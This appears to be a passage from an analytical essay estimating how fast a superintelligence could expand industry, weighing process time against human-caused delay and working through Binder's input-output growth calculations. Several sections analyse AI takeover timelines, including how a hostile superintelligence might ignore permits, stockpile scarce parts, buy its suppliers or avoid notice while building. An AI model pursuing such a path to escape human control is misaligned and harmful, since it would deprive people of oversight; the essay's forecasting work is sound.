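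Slow cases can still count as evidence if their directors vary enough. If builders with very different laws, budgets and skills all took about 15 months, most of that time would probably be process time, since delay caused by people should have varied with those circumstances. But all human directors sleep, communicate at the speed of speech, and take decades to train. Any delay from those traits would appear in every project, so this method can't distinguish it from process time.

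### Rice and cars

One rate that did carry over was the growing time of IR8, a rice variety that the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released in 1966. It ripened in about 130 days. Many traditional varieties flower only after day length changes, so their timing depends on where and when farmers plant them. Day length had little effect on IR8, so farmers in other tropical countries could expect roughly the same timetable. Yields varied much more, because they depended on water, fertiliser and the farmer's skill.

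The 130 days were process time but not a physical limit, since IR36, which the institute released a decade later, ripened in about 110 days. Saving those twenty days took a new method, in this case a new seed, and a new director with the same seed could not have done it. This matters for a superintelligence because it might change the production method as well as the management.

Human arrangements around a fixed process can change, as they did in a Malaysian village that Steel discusses and Trott describes at length. Irrigation let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, so they had to clear the first crop quickly to plant the second. Landowners could not make the rice grow faster, so they sped up the harvest by renting combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers. Wages for poor villagers suffered, and the feasts and bonuses that landowners had used to keep labourers loyal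 declined. A forecast based on how the village had harvested before would have been wrong, even with the right figure for how long rice takes to grow.

At the car plant in Fremont, California, the rate of production per hour of labour changed when the management did. General Motors closed the plant in 1982. It reopened in 1984 as NUMMI, a joint venture that Toyota managed, with a workforce drawn mostly from the old one. John Krafcik, who studied the plant while at MIT, calculated that General Motors had used about 43 hours of labour per car there in 1978. Under Toyota it took about 21 hours in 1986, close to the 18 at Toyota's own plant in Takaoka.

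These figures measure hours of work rather than calendar months, but the model applies in the same way. At least half of the 43 hours General Motors took to assemble a car depended on the director, but somebody with only the company's figures could have thought the job required all 43. The comparison is imperfect because the plant also got a different car to build, some new equipment and a new agreement with the union. An improvement that one director achieves also doesn't automatically carry over to the next. General Motors struggled for years to repeat the result in its other plants, although its managers could visit Fremont and watch.

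### A thousandfold rise in energy use

*AI Timelines*, a 2023 written debate between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes forecasts of when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as today. Kokotajlo, who later worked on AI 2027, gave a median date of 2031, which requires energy use to double about every ten months. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave a median of 2177, which requires it to double about every fifteen years.

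One reader put the chance of such a rise within 10 to 20 years below 0.1%. He noted that the world's annual energy use took about a century to grow tenfold, from roughly 18,000 terawatt-hours around 1920 to 180,000 in 2022, and the fastest doubling in his figures took 18 years. He also said that people need 5 to 10 years to build a medium or large power plant even without legal constraints, and that AGI is "very unlikely" to build an individual plant much faster, although it could build more of them at once.

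The assumption enters with that judgement about AGI. The reader removes one part of H by leaving out legal constraints, then treats the remaining 5 to 10 years as if they were all P. He does not say which steps take that long or why another director could not shorten them. Those years might still include time spent on financing, design, scheduling and finding skilled welders. He could be right about power plants, but he would need to describe the work to show it.

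His concession about building more plants at once also matters more than he allows. A long construction time delays growth but doesn't fix its rate. If each plant takes five years, there is time for two rounds of building in ten years and four in twenty. To raise capacity a thousandfold, each round would have to multiply it by about 32 with two rounds, or 5.6 with four. The supply of turbines, steel and workers might well rule out such enormous increases, but that depends on how much can be built in parallel, which the construction time of a single plant doesn't settle.

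The reader then gives an argument that doesn't depend on the assumption. Even if AGI could build plants instantly, he points out, known reserves of oil, gas and coal, which he puts at 250 years of present consumption, would last three months at a thousand times the rate. That limit holds whoever directs the building, but it applies only to those fuels, and people who expect a thousandfold rise usually have solar power or fusion in mind.

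Another reader tried to exclude one kind of human-made delay, ignorance, from the Manhattan Project's timeline. He wrote that the project would probably have taken four years even with a complete blueprint for the atomic bomb and a list of where to find the materials. This is the right sort of exercise, but four years is too high an estimate of the process time. The US Army took over the project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, about three years later, without the blueprint.

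Someone on the fast side conceded that anything resembling human industrial society would not achieve a thousandfold rise in twenty years, but argued that a million superintelligences in command of an obedient country might design an economy that grows much faster. So both sides accepted the historical rate as a forecast for people and disagreed about whether it applies to superintelligences. The reply gave no estimate of process time either. Someone else pointed out that fruit flies double their biomass in two days, but using living things instead of human industry as the comparison needs its own justification.

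### The case for starting from the observed rate

Someone who extrapolates from the human rate can accept all of this and still have a good reply. Nobody has data on other kinds of director, so any other figure for the AI-directed rate has to come from a theory, and somebody who wants a particular answer can usually find a theory that gives it. The human rate at least comes from real projects, so it reflects snags that a theorist would forget to include. On this view, it is the least arbitrary place to start, and anyone who departs from it should explain why.

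Erdil defended something close to this in the debate with Cotra and colleagues. He described a "general skepticism of arguments that imply wild conclusions", and said it mattered most for forecasts of a thousandfold rise. He could imagine equally compelling stories for and against such a rise, and did not trust himself to judge between them. He compared himself to a bettor who defers partly to the market because his own model may be wrong. Kokotajlo thought this was a poor guide to the truth compared with building models and arguing about them.

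AI progress since then has favoured Kokotajlo's view. Later comments on *AI Timelines* describe it as substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario. This counts against Erdil's general caution, but it doesn't test the energy forecast, because progress in software doesn't show how fast power plants can be built. Erdil has since said that he expects the economy to eventually double every year or two, so his doubts about fast timelines didn't commit him to thinking that human rates of growth will last.

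The defence has two problems. First, "we have to start somewhere" is also the usual excuse for simple induction, and Trott asks why, in the absence of knowledge, anyone should presume that the two cases are similar rather than different. The presumption is weaker here than it would be between two construction firms, because a superintelligence differs from human managers in known ways. Second, there is no single observed rate. The stock of industrial robots doubles in about eight years under ordinary demand, whereas Denain and Rivière's wartime comparison suggests that yearly output could double in 10 to 20 months. Choosing between them brings back some of the arbitrariness that the defence was supposed to remove.

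It would still be reasonable for a forecaster to give the human rate a lot of weight.

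## Which delays come from people and which from the work itself

Completion dates alone cannot separate human-made delay from process time, so anyone who wants the split has to find out what the builders were waiting for. The split sets a ceiling on how much a better director could achieve. Take an invented factory project that lasts 36 months, of which 24 are human-made delay and 12 are process time. If a superintelligence shrinks the delay by a factor of k, the project takes

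24/k + 12 months.

Halving the delay shortens the project to 24 months. Cutting the delay to a tenth shortens the project to 14.4 months, 2.5 times as fast as before. Even with no delay, the project still takes 12 months, so removing delay can make it at most three times as fast. To finish ten times as fast, in 3.6 months, a superintelligence would have to shorten the process time too.

People who expect a superintelligence to build quickly usually attribute human delays to coordination, regulation, capital and skill. All four do slow building today, but a superintelligence would overcome some much more easily than others.

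### Coordination

Coordination problems held back mechanised cotton spinning in France even though the technology already worked. Owners had to move workers from their homes into factories, and nobody yet knew how best to run a factory. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, collected archival records of individual plants. They found that the industry's productivity grew mainly because the worst plants disappeared, which suggests that owners spent decades learning how to organise the work.

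A superintelligence might skip much of that learning by working out a good layout before anything was built. It could also track every worker and delivery on a site and change the schedule within seconds of a problem.

Coordinating with outsiders is harder. One commenter on Forethought's podcast about the physical economy pointed out that prices carry information about both what it takes to make something and what people will accept. An AI could work out how much wood and labour a chair takes without asking a carpenter. But it couldn't easily work out what pay would persuade a particular person to dig trenches, so it would have to make offers and wait for answers, as firms do now.

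### Regulation

Rules slow construction in many places. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, says legal limits on building have pushed house prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. He also thinks safety rules made nuclear power uncompetitive in most countries, although it was already much safer than fossil fuels.

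Shulman still expects very fast construction, because a superintelligence would need only some governments to allow it. The United Arab Emirates built up Dubai partly by offering businesses favourable rules. If robot factories could raise a country's income a hundredfold, he thinks some government would permit them and its rivals would feel pressure to follow. He considers nuclear power a poor comparison because it offered a country somewhat cheaper electricity and cleaner air, not enormous wealth or military dominance. AI lawyers and officials could also get through paperwork faster.

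This is a good argument that a ban would be hard to keep up everywhere, but a weaker one about the first year or two. A country with loose regulations would still have to import machine tools, transformers and chips from countries with their own rules. A project's opponents could use cheap AI lawyers too. And if a law gives the public 60 days to comment, even a perfect application can't be approved sooner. How far a superintelligence escaped regulation would depend heavily on what governments chose to do, and its intelligence would help mainly by changing their minds or finding ways around their rules.

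### Capital

Lack of money stops many ordinary projects, but it would probably be the easiest of the four limits to remove. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in six weeks, a return high enough to attract investors without a superintelligence persuading them.

However, "capital" also means the machines themselves, and money can't immediately create more of those. Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, raising the prices of physical goods at first. Idle factories would restart, but he still thinks the economy's total output would take several years to double, partly because the machine tools for making robots are scarce. In the current data centre boom, companies with more money than they can quickly spend still wait over two years for large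 transformers.

### Skill

The CSIS paper *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates that by 2030 the American AI buildout could need between 63,000 (low scenario) and about 140,000 (high scenario) more skilled tradespeople than the country is on course to have. Each megawatt of AI data centre takes about 1,800 hours of electricians' work, so a one-gigawatt site would occupy 900 electricians for a year.

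These are small numbers for a country with well over 100 million workers. The difficulty is that an apprenticeship takes four to five years, and the people who could teach it earn more on building sites. An electrician with data centre experience can make $80,000 to $120,000 a year, while teaching posts often pay $50,000 to $70,000. (This is a projection of a shortage, so it doesn't measure how many months the shortage adds to any project.)

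Before it had capable robots, a superintelligence could relieve the shortage by guiding novices through a headset, though the law would still require a licensed electrician for some of the work. Once it had the robots, training time would matter far less because, as Shulman points out, developers can copy a trained AI in full, whereas each person has to learn a trade from the beginning.

But somebody has to train the first copy, and Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks this will take a long time. He argues that nobody gets good at a task without practising it, and that AI companies have only writing about most tasks, like someone trying to learn chess from commentary without seeing the games. He doubts that simulation can replace this practice, because an AI shut in a data centre couldn't tell whether its simulated successes would work in the real world. He concludes that superhuman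 ability in most fields will come from slow, expensive deployment.

Reed mainly discusses how a superintelligence could arise. If one already exists, it has by definition overcome much of the problem he describes. But his point still applies to handling materials and running particular machines, which a system could be bad at despite excellent cognitive abilities. The delay from learning these skills depends on how quickly mistakes show. A thousand robots practising welds for a day accumulate almost three years of practice, and every robot can learn from all of it. But adding robots would not reveal within a day whether a new bearing lasts five years, although accelerated wear tests would give some indication.

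### Could AI-directed workers produce ten times as much?

Davidson and Hadshar give the most specific estimate of how much these human limits reduce output. They estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise output tenfold, with factors of 2 for workers, 3 for organisations and 2 for added workers. Each factor looks somewhat high. According to the summary on the forum copy of their Forethought note, the increase could happen "within a few years".

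**Workers.** In the studies that Forethought cites, mostly of manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. To double the typical worker's output, AI would have to make that worker more productive than the best one in 700. Good advice could prevent mistakes and wasted movement, but it can't supply the stamina or quick hands that some of those top workers have. Some readers objected that this range is too low because a bell curve leaves out a few workers who are many times better than average. That seems more plausible for elite office jobs than for bricklaying.

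**Organisations.** The factor of 3 is the estimated productivity gain from raising the average firm to two standard deviations above the mean. Estimates in the cited studies range from 1.7 to 3.7, and Danish data support a figure in the lower half of that range. Fox and Smeets compared firms in eight manufacturing and service industries and found that a firm at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 3.27 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Adjusting for differences in workers' skills cuts the ratio to 2.68. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, a firm two standard deviations above the median makes 2.5 times as much as the median firm, or 2.2 times after the adjustment. The adjusted figure is the right one here because the first factor already counts better workers.

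Office workers moving into manual jobs could double the manual workforce only where the two groups are about the same size. That might be true of a rich country, but worldwide far more people do manual work. If a quarter of the world's workers had office jobs and all of them switched, the manual workforce would grow by a third. Many would presumably rather live on savings or benefits than switch.

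Multiplying 1.5 for workers, 2.2 for organisations and 1.3 for added workers gives a total of 4.3. This assumes that extra labour always has machines to use. If the stock of machines stayed fixed, and 1% more labour raised output by about two-thirds of 1%, the total would fall to 3.4. AI might also run firms better than any human firm has been run, and we can't estimate how much that would add from the spread among existing firms. But a threefold or fourfold rise is easier to defend than a tenfold one, and would still equal more than a decade of growth at a six-year doubling time.

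### What a superintelligence would still have to wait for

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, as an economist might ask how much an air force gains from more pilots when it has run out of planes. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, lists five things that limit intelligence or have to accompany it:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, hardware and people respond only so fast;
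- the need for data, which even brilliant particle physicists lack until somebody builds a bigger accelerator;
- intrinsic complexity, since some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead;
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments;
- physical laws.

Of the factors Amodei lists, only the fourth, constraints from humans, is a delay that people create. The speed of the outside world mostly reflects how long physical processes take, and missing data and complexity add to that time by requiring more experiments. Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He expects these factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, and intelligence to find ways around many of them later.

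His distinction between the short and the long run also applies to building. Concrete poured on site needs days or weeks to gain strength, no matter who ordered it. But precast concrete manufacturers heat their pieces with steam so they can lift them within a day, and a builder who needs a wall quickly can buy one. A container ship takes weeks to cross the Pacific, but a redesigned product might use local parts, and planes can carry light parts. As with the faster-ripening rice, a new method can cut the process time, but finding one might take months of trials.

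Equipment lead times are harder to classify. The podcast episode *The AI Buildout Has a Physical Speed Limit* features Jon Billow of the electrical manufacturer and installer BNS, who tracks lead times for power equipment and thinks AI forecasters overlook them. Much of a lead time may be time spent in a queue, though the title calls the limit physical. If a transformer factory makes 100 units a year and has orders for 250, a new customer waits two and a half years, even if each unit takes only a few months to make.

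To the customer, that wait looks like process time, because better management of the building site can't shorten it. The transformer factory's managers could shorten it by adding shifts, simplifying designs or building a second production line. But a second line would need its own steel, winding machines and trained staff, and the lead time for each is also partly queue and partly process. Finding the true process time would require tracing the whole supply chain, which nobody seems to have done for a robot factory.

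The invented project shows how much depends on these judgements.

| What the 36 months contained | Process time | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| The original split | 12 months | 3 times |
| 4 of the 12 months were a queue at a human-run supplier | 8 months | 4.5 times |
| The same, and a different method saves 4 more months | 4 months | 9 times |
| Instead, 6 of the 24 "human" months were inspectors waiting for material tests | 18 months | 2 times |

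Reclassifying a few months of delay from people to the work itself, or the reverse, changes the ceiling by more than a factor of four. A superintelligence would have to expand the supplier's capacity to remove the queue in the second row for everyone, because paying to jump ahead would shorten only its own wait.

### Experiments that depend on earlier experiments

New methods need testing, and some tests can't start until others have finished. Suppose engineers need 20 rounds of trials to perfect a new way of casting robot parts. Each round takes four weeks to run, and people then need two weeks to analyse the results and plan the next round, so the work takes 120 weeks. An AI that analysed and planned instantly would finish in 80 weeks, only 1.5 times as fast. If it also learned enough from each round to need only ten, it would finish in 40 weeks. To finish in 12 weeks, it would have to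 perfect the method in three rounds.

Thinking faster therefore helps much less than needing fewer trials. *A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who expects minds much smarter than ours to learn from less evidence. He cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, so AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed, each taking little time and no materials. Nobody has a perfect simulation of molten metal in a new mould, and each real trial takes hours and uses up a mould.

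Running many trials at once helps, up to a point. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast, Epoch After Hours, criticised a standard model of economic growth in which adding enough researchers can make technology advance arbitrarily fast. He gave the example of an assembly line, where sending more engineers would speed up improvements, but he thinks it "just can't be right" that the pace would keep rising without limit.

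Amodei has some evidence that research often waits on ideas instead of experiments. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks many such discoveries are independent of one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel, and that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. If manufacturing has similar overlooked ideas, then some delays that seem physical are really due to a shortage of skill. One reader of the forum copy of *Machines of Loving Grace* thought even Amodei was too cautious, and doubted that anyone could confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of his bottlenecks. It's fair to say such ways may exist, but we still wouldn't know how long it would take to find them.

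### Would a superintelligence learn more from each robot it built?

Manufacturers also learn by producing. On an experience curve, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost of a unit by a constant percentage. In the studies that Davidson and Hadshar collected, costs halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy industries, about 3 in the economy as a whole and 0.2 in computer chips. Their timetable for the robot stage relies on these records of human-run industry.

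One reader of the forum copy thought a superintelligence would have a steeper learning curve because it would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience. The reply was that it might learn, say, ten times as much from each robot, but that this would be a one-off gain. On this view, it would reach any given cost with a tenth of the production, but its costs would still fall at the same rate per doubling of production as they do for people.

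To compare the two views, suppose that costs halve every three doublings under human management and every 1.5 doublings on a steeper AI curve. The table shows how many times cheaper a robot becomes in each case.

| Further doublings of production | Human curve | Same slope, ten times the learning per robot | Steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 8.6 | 16 |
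| 9 | 8 | 17 | 64 |

The dispute hardly matters for the first three doublings, when the one-off gain makes robots slightly cheaper than the steeper curve does. By nine doublings, the steeper curve makes them almost four times cheaper than the one-off gain does. Davidson and Hadshar assume that halving the cost of making robots doubles how fast they multiply, so the growth rate would differ by the same factor. The slope therefore matters for how extreme an industrial explosion becomes, but much less for the early years, when a fast takeover would have to happen.

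The main argument against a steeper slope is that it implies an ever-growing advantage. A superintelligence that began by learning ten times as much per robot would eventually have to learn a thousand times as much, and it isn't obvious why. The defender of the steeper slope answered that engineers who know physics can build a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt, whereas builders without that knowledge might have needed a thousand failures. He also argued that ten-year-olds making robots with their parents' money would probably get stuck at bad, expensive ones, and that making ten times as many wouldn't help.

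By the end, the two had moved closer. Both could accept that people might hit a plateau that a superintelligence would pass, and that its progress would look like a steeper curve from the point where people stopped. The industry figures can't settle the matter because they compare different technologies, all under human management. Comparing rival firms that make the same product would better test how much the slope depends on who directs the work.

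### Working through human owners, courts and suppliers

The discussion so far has assumed that the superintelligence is free to direct the work. At first, though, it would probably own no land or factories, and in most places it couldn't sign a contract in its own name. It would rely on companies whose boards meet monthly, suppliers who answer the phone during office hours, and courts with long waiting lists. Until it had its own machines, it would face much of the same delay as the people it relied on.

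This can remove most of the gain. Suppose that 10 of the 24 months of human-made delay in the invented project come from the builder's own organisation, and 14 come from waiting for other people. Thinking faster doesn't shorten the 14 months, so a superintelligence that makes its own organisation ten times as fast finishes in 1 + 14 + 12 = 27 months instead of 36, only 1.3 times as fast.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", defend a broader version of this objection. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the steps they expect each advance to go through: invention, then products, then adoption, then changes to organisations, laws and norms. A review in the online law journal Jotwell says they see the later steps as slow, messy and bound to human society. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says the transformative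 effects will unfold "over decades". They also doubt that a superintelligence could emerge from a laboratory before these steps happen, so their timetable doesn't directly address what one would do if it did. But a newly arrived superintelligence would still run into the later steps they describe.

Delays that come from people can be shortened. Boards hold emergency meetings and suppliers add night shifts when somebody pays enough, as they did in wartime. A superintelligence with money could also buy its suppliers, which would turn some of the 14 months of waiting into delay inside its own organisation, where it can act. Shulman expects firms run entirely by AIs to drive out firms that depend on human decisions. If so, AIs would replace more of the people a superintelligence has to wait for, although driving out competitors usually takes years.

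A superintelligence could also start in many places at once. Suppose permits typically take 12 months but vary between jurisdictions, with the same spread as the builders in the earlier example (σ = 0.5). Somebody who applied in 20 similar places could expect the fastest permit in under five months. This speeds up getting a first site, when any of the 20 will do, but doesn't help when the plan requires all of them.

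Amodei notes that an aligned AI, one that shares human aims, wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to go faster. A hostile superintelligence might ignore the rules and skip the wait for permits, but it would still need steel, electricity and deliveries from people who might notice. Outside analysts already track data centre construction with satellite images, so a large factory would be hard to hide unless a government protected it.

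The superintelligence's dependence on human suppliers would also fade gradually. Even a factory network that made 95% of its own parts would stop if a human-run supplier stopped delivering the other 5%. The superintelligence could prepare by stockpiling whatever is small, durable and hard to make, such as chips and precision bearings. It could fit a few years' supply of those in a warehouse, but not of steel or electricity. It would therefore need its own mines, smelters and power plants, or continued access to ours, long before it needed to make every component itself.

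## What production data imply if labour is no longer scarce

A network of mines, smelters and robot factories could grow by making more of its own equipment. Its growth rate would depend largely on how much equipment it takes to make equipment, and governments have collected data on that for decades. In his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder uses such data to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year.

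That rate differs from the eight-year doubling time for industrial robots because it doesn't depend on how fast human-run companies have chosen to expand. Binder uses data from human industry only for what production requires, such as the steel in a car and the presses in a car plant. Car makers have little reason to double their factories every year, since they couldn't find the workers to staff them.

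### Machines that make machines

An input-output table shows what each industry buys from every other. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, gives the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and, according to Binder, used it in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

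Binder combines the table with data on capital requirements, which are the buildings and equipment an industry needs to produce a given amount per year, and on depreciation, the rate at which they wear out. Together, the three sets of data determine the maximum growth rate, which is how fast the economy can expand with given methods if it reinvests everything it makes.

A small invented economy shows how. It makes only machines and steel, and its labour is free.

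- Each new machine contains 0.4 tonnes of steel, and making a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 tonnes.
- The machine works needs 0.75 machines for every machine it makes per year. The steelworks needs one machine for every tonne it makes per year.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy makes 100 machines a year. They contain 40 tonnes of steel, so the steelworks has to make 50 tonnes, because it uses 10 itself. The machine works needs 75 machines and the steelworks 50, or 125 altogether. Of those, 12.5 wear out each year, which leaves 87.5 of the 100 new machines to enlarge the stock. The growth rate is

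g = 87.5 / 125 = 0.70 per year,

and the doubling time is 0.69 / 0.70, or about one year.

For an economy with hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

(I − A − D) v = g B v.

Here v lists the output of each industry, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged. A contains the inputs each industry uses up, D contains the replacements for worn-out capital, and B contains the capital requirements. Output left over after inputs and replacements becomes new capital, and all industries grow at the same rate g. Solving the equation also gives the mix of industries that grows fastest. In the small economy, that mix is two machines for every tonne of steel. In Binder's American economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%.

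### Doubling times with today's methods

Binder applied this to 398 American industries as they were in 2017 and added robots and computing as two more industries. He assumes that a $30,000 robot working almost non-stop replaces about four full-time workers, and that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years. Each row adds a complication to the rows above it.

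| Included in the calculation | Plants run as they do now | Plants run as in wartime | Plants run every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Typical consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

With robots and computing paid for, output doubles in about 1.2 years at current utilisation. Costlier mining and construction lags would lengthen that, but running plants around the clock, with stops for maintenance, would bring it back to 1.2 years. If plants never stopped, output would double in about nine months. Binder expects a robot economy's doubling time to fall between those nine months and 1.2 years.

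Data from other rich countries give similar results. Across 16 of them the average doubling time with free labour is 1.3 years, ranging from 1.0 in France and Finland to 1.8 in Germany. (Binder leaves out Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data.)

The cost of replacing labour matters more than Binder sometimes suggests. He writes in his article for AI Frontiers that a tenfold increase in this cost would not significantly affect the growth rate. In his figures, it lengthens the doubling time at current utilisation from 1.2 years to 2.1. That is still very fast for an economy, but the difference matters when predicting a takeover within three years.

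The headline figure also looks optimistic about energy. Binder calculates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's remaining oil. If the economy ran entirely on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, the doubling time at wartime utilisation would be 1.5 years even before counting construction lags, compared with 1.0 in the table. Coal and gas could postpone the switch to solar for several doublings if those in charge were willing to disregard the effect on the climate.

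Slow construction lowers the maximum growth rate surprisingly little. Binder's table assumes an average wait of six months between spending money on a building and being able to use it. Since builders buy materials gradually, that corresponds to a construction time of about a year, which is slower than the best human builders manage. When he raises the wait to two years for buildings and six months for equipment, output still doubles in about a year and a half at wartime utilisation. A permit that delays every factory by a year would therefore not bring growth back down to today's rates, as long as the economy can keep starting more factories in the meantime.

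These rates are far above anything in the historical record. The forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth* gives South Korea as an example of very fast growth in a human-run economy. Its capital stock grew about 13% a year, doubling every five to six years. Binder attributes the gap to the shortage of workers.

### Getting there from today's economy

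Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for this kind of growth, with plenty of shops, houses and offices but too few factories that make machines. To see the effect, suppose the invented economy has 500 machines that make shoes in addition to its 125 that make machines and steel, and that people insist on having as many shoes as before.

The shoe factories now wear out 50 machines a year. Of the 100 new machines, 12.5 replace worn ones in the machine works and steelworks, 50 go to the shoe factories, and 37.5 are left for growth. The total number of machines initially grows at 6% a year and takes 3.6 years to double. But the next doubling takes 1.5 years and the one after that 1.2, because the shoe factories take a smaller and smaller share of the new machines.

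Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how fast 71 American industries could grow if labour were no longer scarce. An imaginary planner chooses where to invest while keeping consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Energy supply grows most slowly because the industry is already large and its plants need a lot of capital. Binder therefore uses it as his measure of the whole economy. With present working hours and no construction lags, the first doubling of energy output takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 years and the third 1.5 years.

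Wartime working hours shorten the first doubling to 2.4 years. Construction lags lengthen it again, and slow it more than they slow later growth. With a half-year lag and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range, and even in a cautious case, with a one-year lag and 30% saved, it takes less than seven.

The widely quoted annual doubling applies to an economy several years after full automation. If the fast-takeover claim required the whole industrial base to double first, that doubling would take longer than the claim's window in Binder's central case.

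A superintelligence with access to the existing grid may be able to run a very large robot workforce without waiting for the energy supply to double. In the same model, America has about 20 million robots by the fourth year. At roughly one kilowatt each, they would draw 20 gigawatts, or about 4% of America's current average electricity use, not counting the data centres that control them. Whether 20 million robots would be enough for a takeover is a military and political question. Four years is also at the slow end of "months or a few years".

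Starting small also takes longer. Binder considers investors who divert part of the present economy's output to build a separate robot economy, which then reinvests everything it makes. If they divert 13% of GDP, roughly what America now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert 0.1%, doubling takes twelve years. For a superintelligence that had to begin with a few billion dollars and a hidden site, the time would be much closer to twelve years than to five.

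### Cheaper and older ways of making things

Companies chose today's production methods to suit today's prices. Labour is expensive, so they buy elaborate machines to save it, and interest rates are low, so they build things to last. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how much faster an economy could grow if companies chose again, using only methods that exist or once existed.

The adjustment Binder trusts most removes whatever is there for the workers, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. If construction times also match the fastest on record, this adjustment alone gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year, a doubling every nine and a half months. He then assumes that AI manages average plants more like the best ones, that equipment is cheaper and wears out sooner, and that more robots replace specialised machines. These changes raise the rate to 1.28 per year,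 a doubling every six and a half months.

If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine. The machine hardly matters for nearly all of that time, so it would have been better to build something flimsier and cheaper and use the savings to expand sooner. It is less clear how far engineers could take this. Binder says his upper limits for each type of equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude, with no measurements behind them.

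Binder also looked at old input-output tables. With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as the economy of 2017. Most industrial progress since then has come from replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but requires more capital for each tonne of steel. Once robots make labour cheap, the old steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment becomes the better choice. Choosing the best production method from five different years for each of the 97 products he could compare, and adding his other adjustments apart from the extra labour, gives a growth rate as high as 1.84 per year. His overall estimate is between 1 and 2, or a doubling every four to eight months.

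At these speeds, waiting matters more. Suppose each unit of capital produces a units of new capital per year, and new capital starts working after a delay of τ years. Then the growth rate satisfies

g = a · e^(−gτ).

| Delay before new capital works | Doubling time if a = 0.8 | Doubling time if a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 8.5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months |

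Making capital twice as productive halves the doubling time when there is no construction delay, but shortens it by only about a third when the delay is two years. Better production methods therefore help most where an AI can also build quickly.

Part 3 assumes that a superintelligence could avoid much of the human-made delay. Binder removes all regulatory time and leaves out suppliers' queues, so a transformer takes the three months needed to build it rather than the years customers wait. That is reasonable for finding a maximum, but the result is therefore not evidence that a superintelligence would escape those delays. He also has not repeated the transition calculation with the better recipes, so the four to eight months again describe an economy that has already changed its mix of industries.

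### Two simpler estimates

Davidson and Hadshar's timetable for an industrial explosion begins with robots doubling in about a year. They reached that figure in two much cruder ways. One used capital turnover, the time equipment takes to produce goods worth as much as itself, and the other used the time a robot's work would take to pay for the robot. Both gave about one year.

Binder's data give a similar result for capital turnover. He values America's productive capital, including roads and public utilities, at about $34 trillion. American GDP in 2017 was around $19.5 trillion. If all of that had become new capital, the stock would have grown at 19.5 / 34 = 0.57 per year and doubled in 1.2 years, or slightly longer allowing for wear. This single division gives almost the same answer as the calculation from 398 industries because both reflect the fact that a rich economy's productive capital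 is worth less than two years of its output. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but it isn't independent confirmation, since both methods assume that labour is free and that an economy which provides haircuts and makes films could make lathes instead.

Payback time measures how quickly a robot earns back its price. It is weak evidence about how soon more robots could exist, because earning enough to buy another robot doesn't produce one. Binder's $30,000 robot does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. It would have to cost about $260,000 for the payback to take a year.

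### How much depends on the assumptions

Full automation is the most important assumption. Binder, commenting on the forum as djbinder, says he assumes that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is finished, and that an AI worker needs about as much computation as a human brain. Estimates of the brain's computation span four orders of magnitude, so costs could be higher than in his tenfold-cost case. He accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher would slow growth greatly, but doubts that they would stay that high for long.

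The data are also in dollars, whereas the argument is about physical quantities such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours. Revaluing every product doesn't change the growth rate, but grouping different products into one industry can distort it. Suppose half of an industry's output needs 50 cents of capital per dollar and the other half needs $1.50. The average in the table is $1, but an economy that uses only the second half needs 50% more capital than that.

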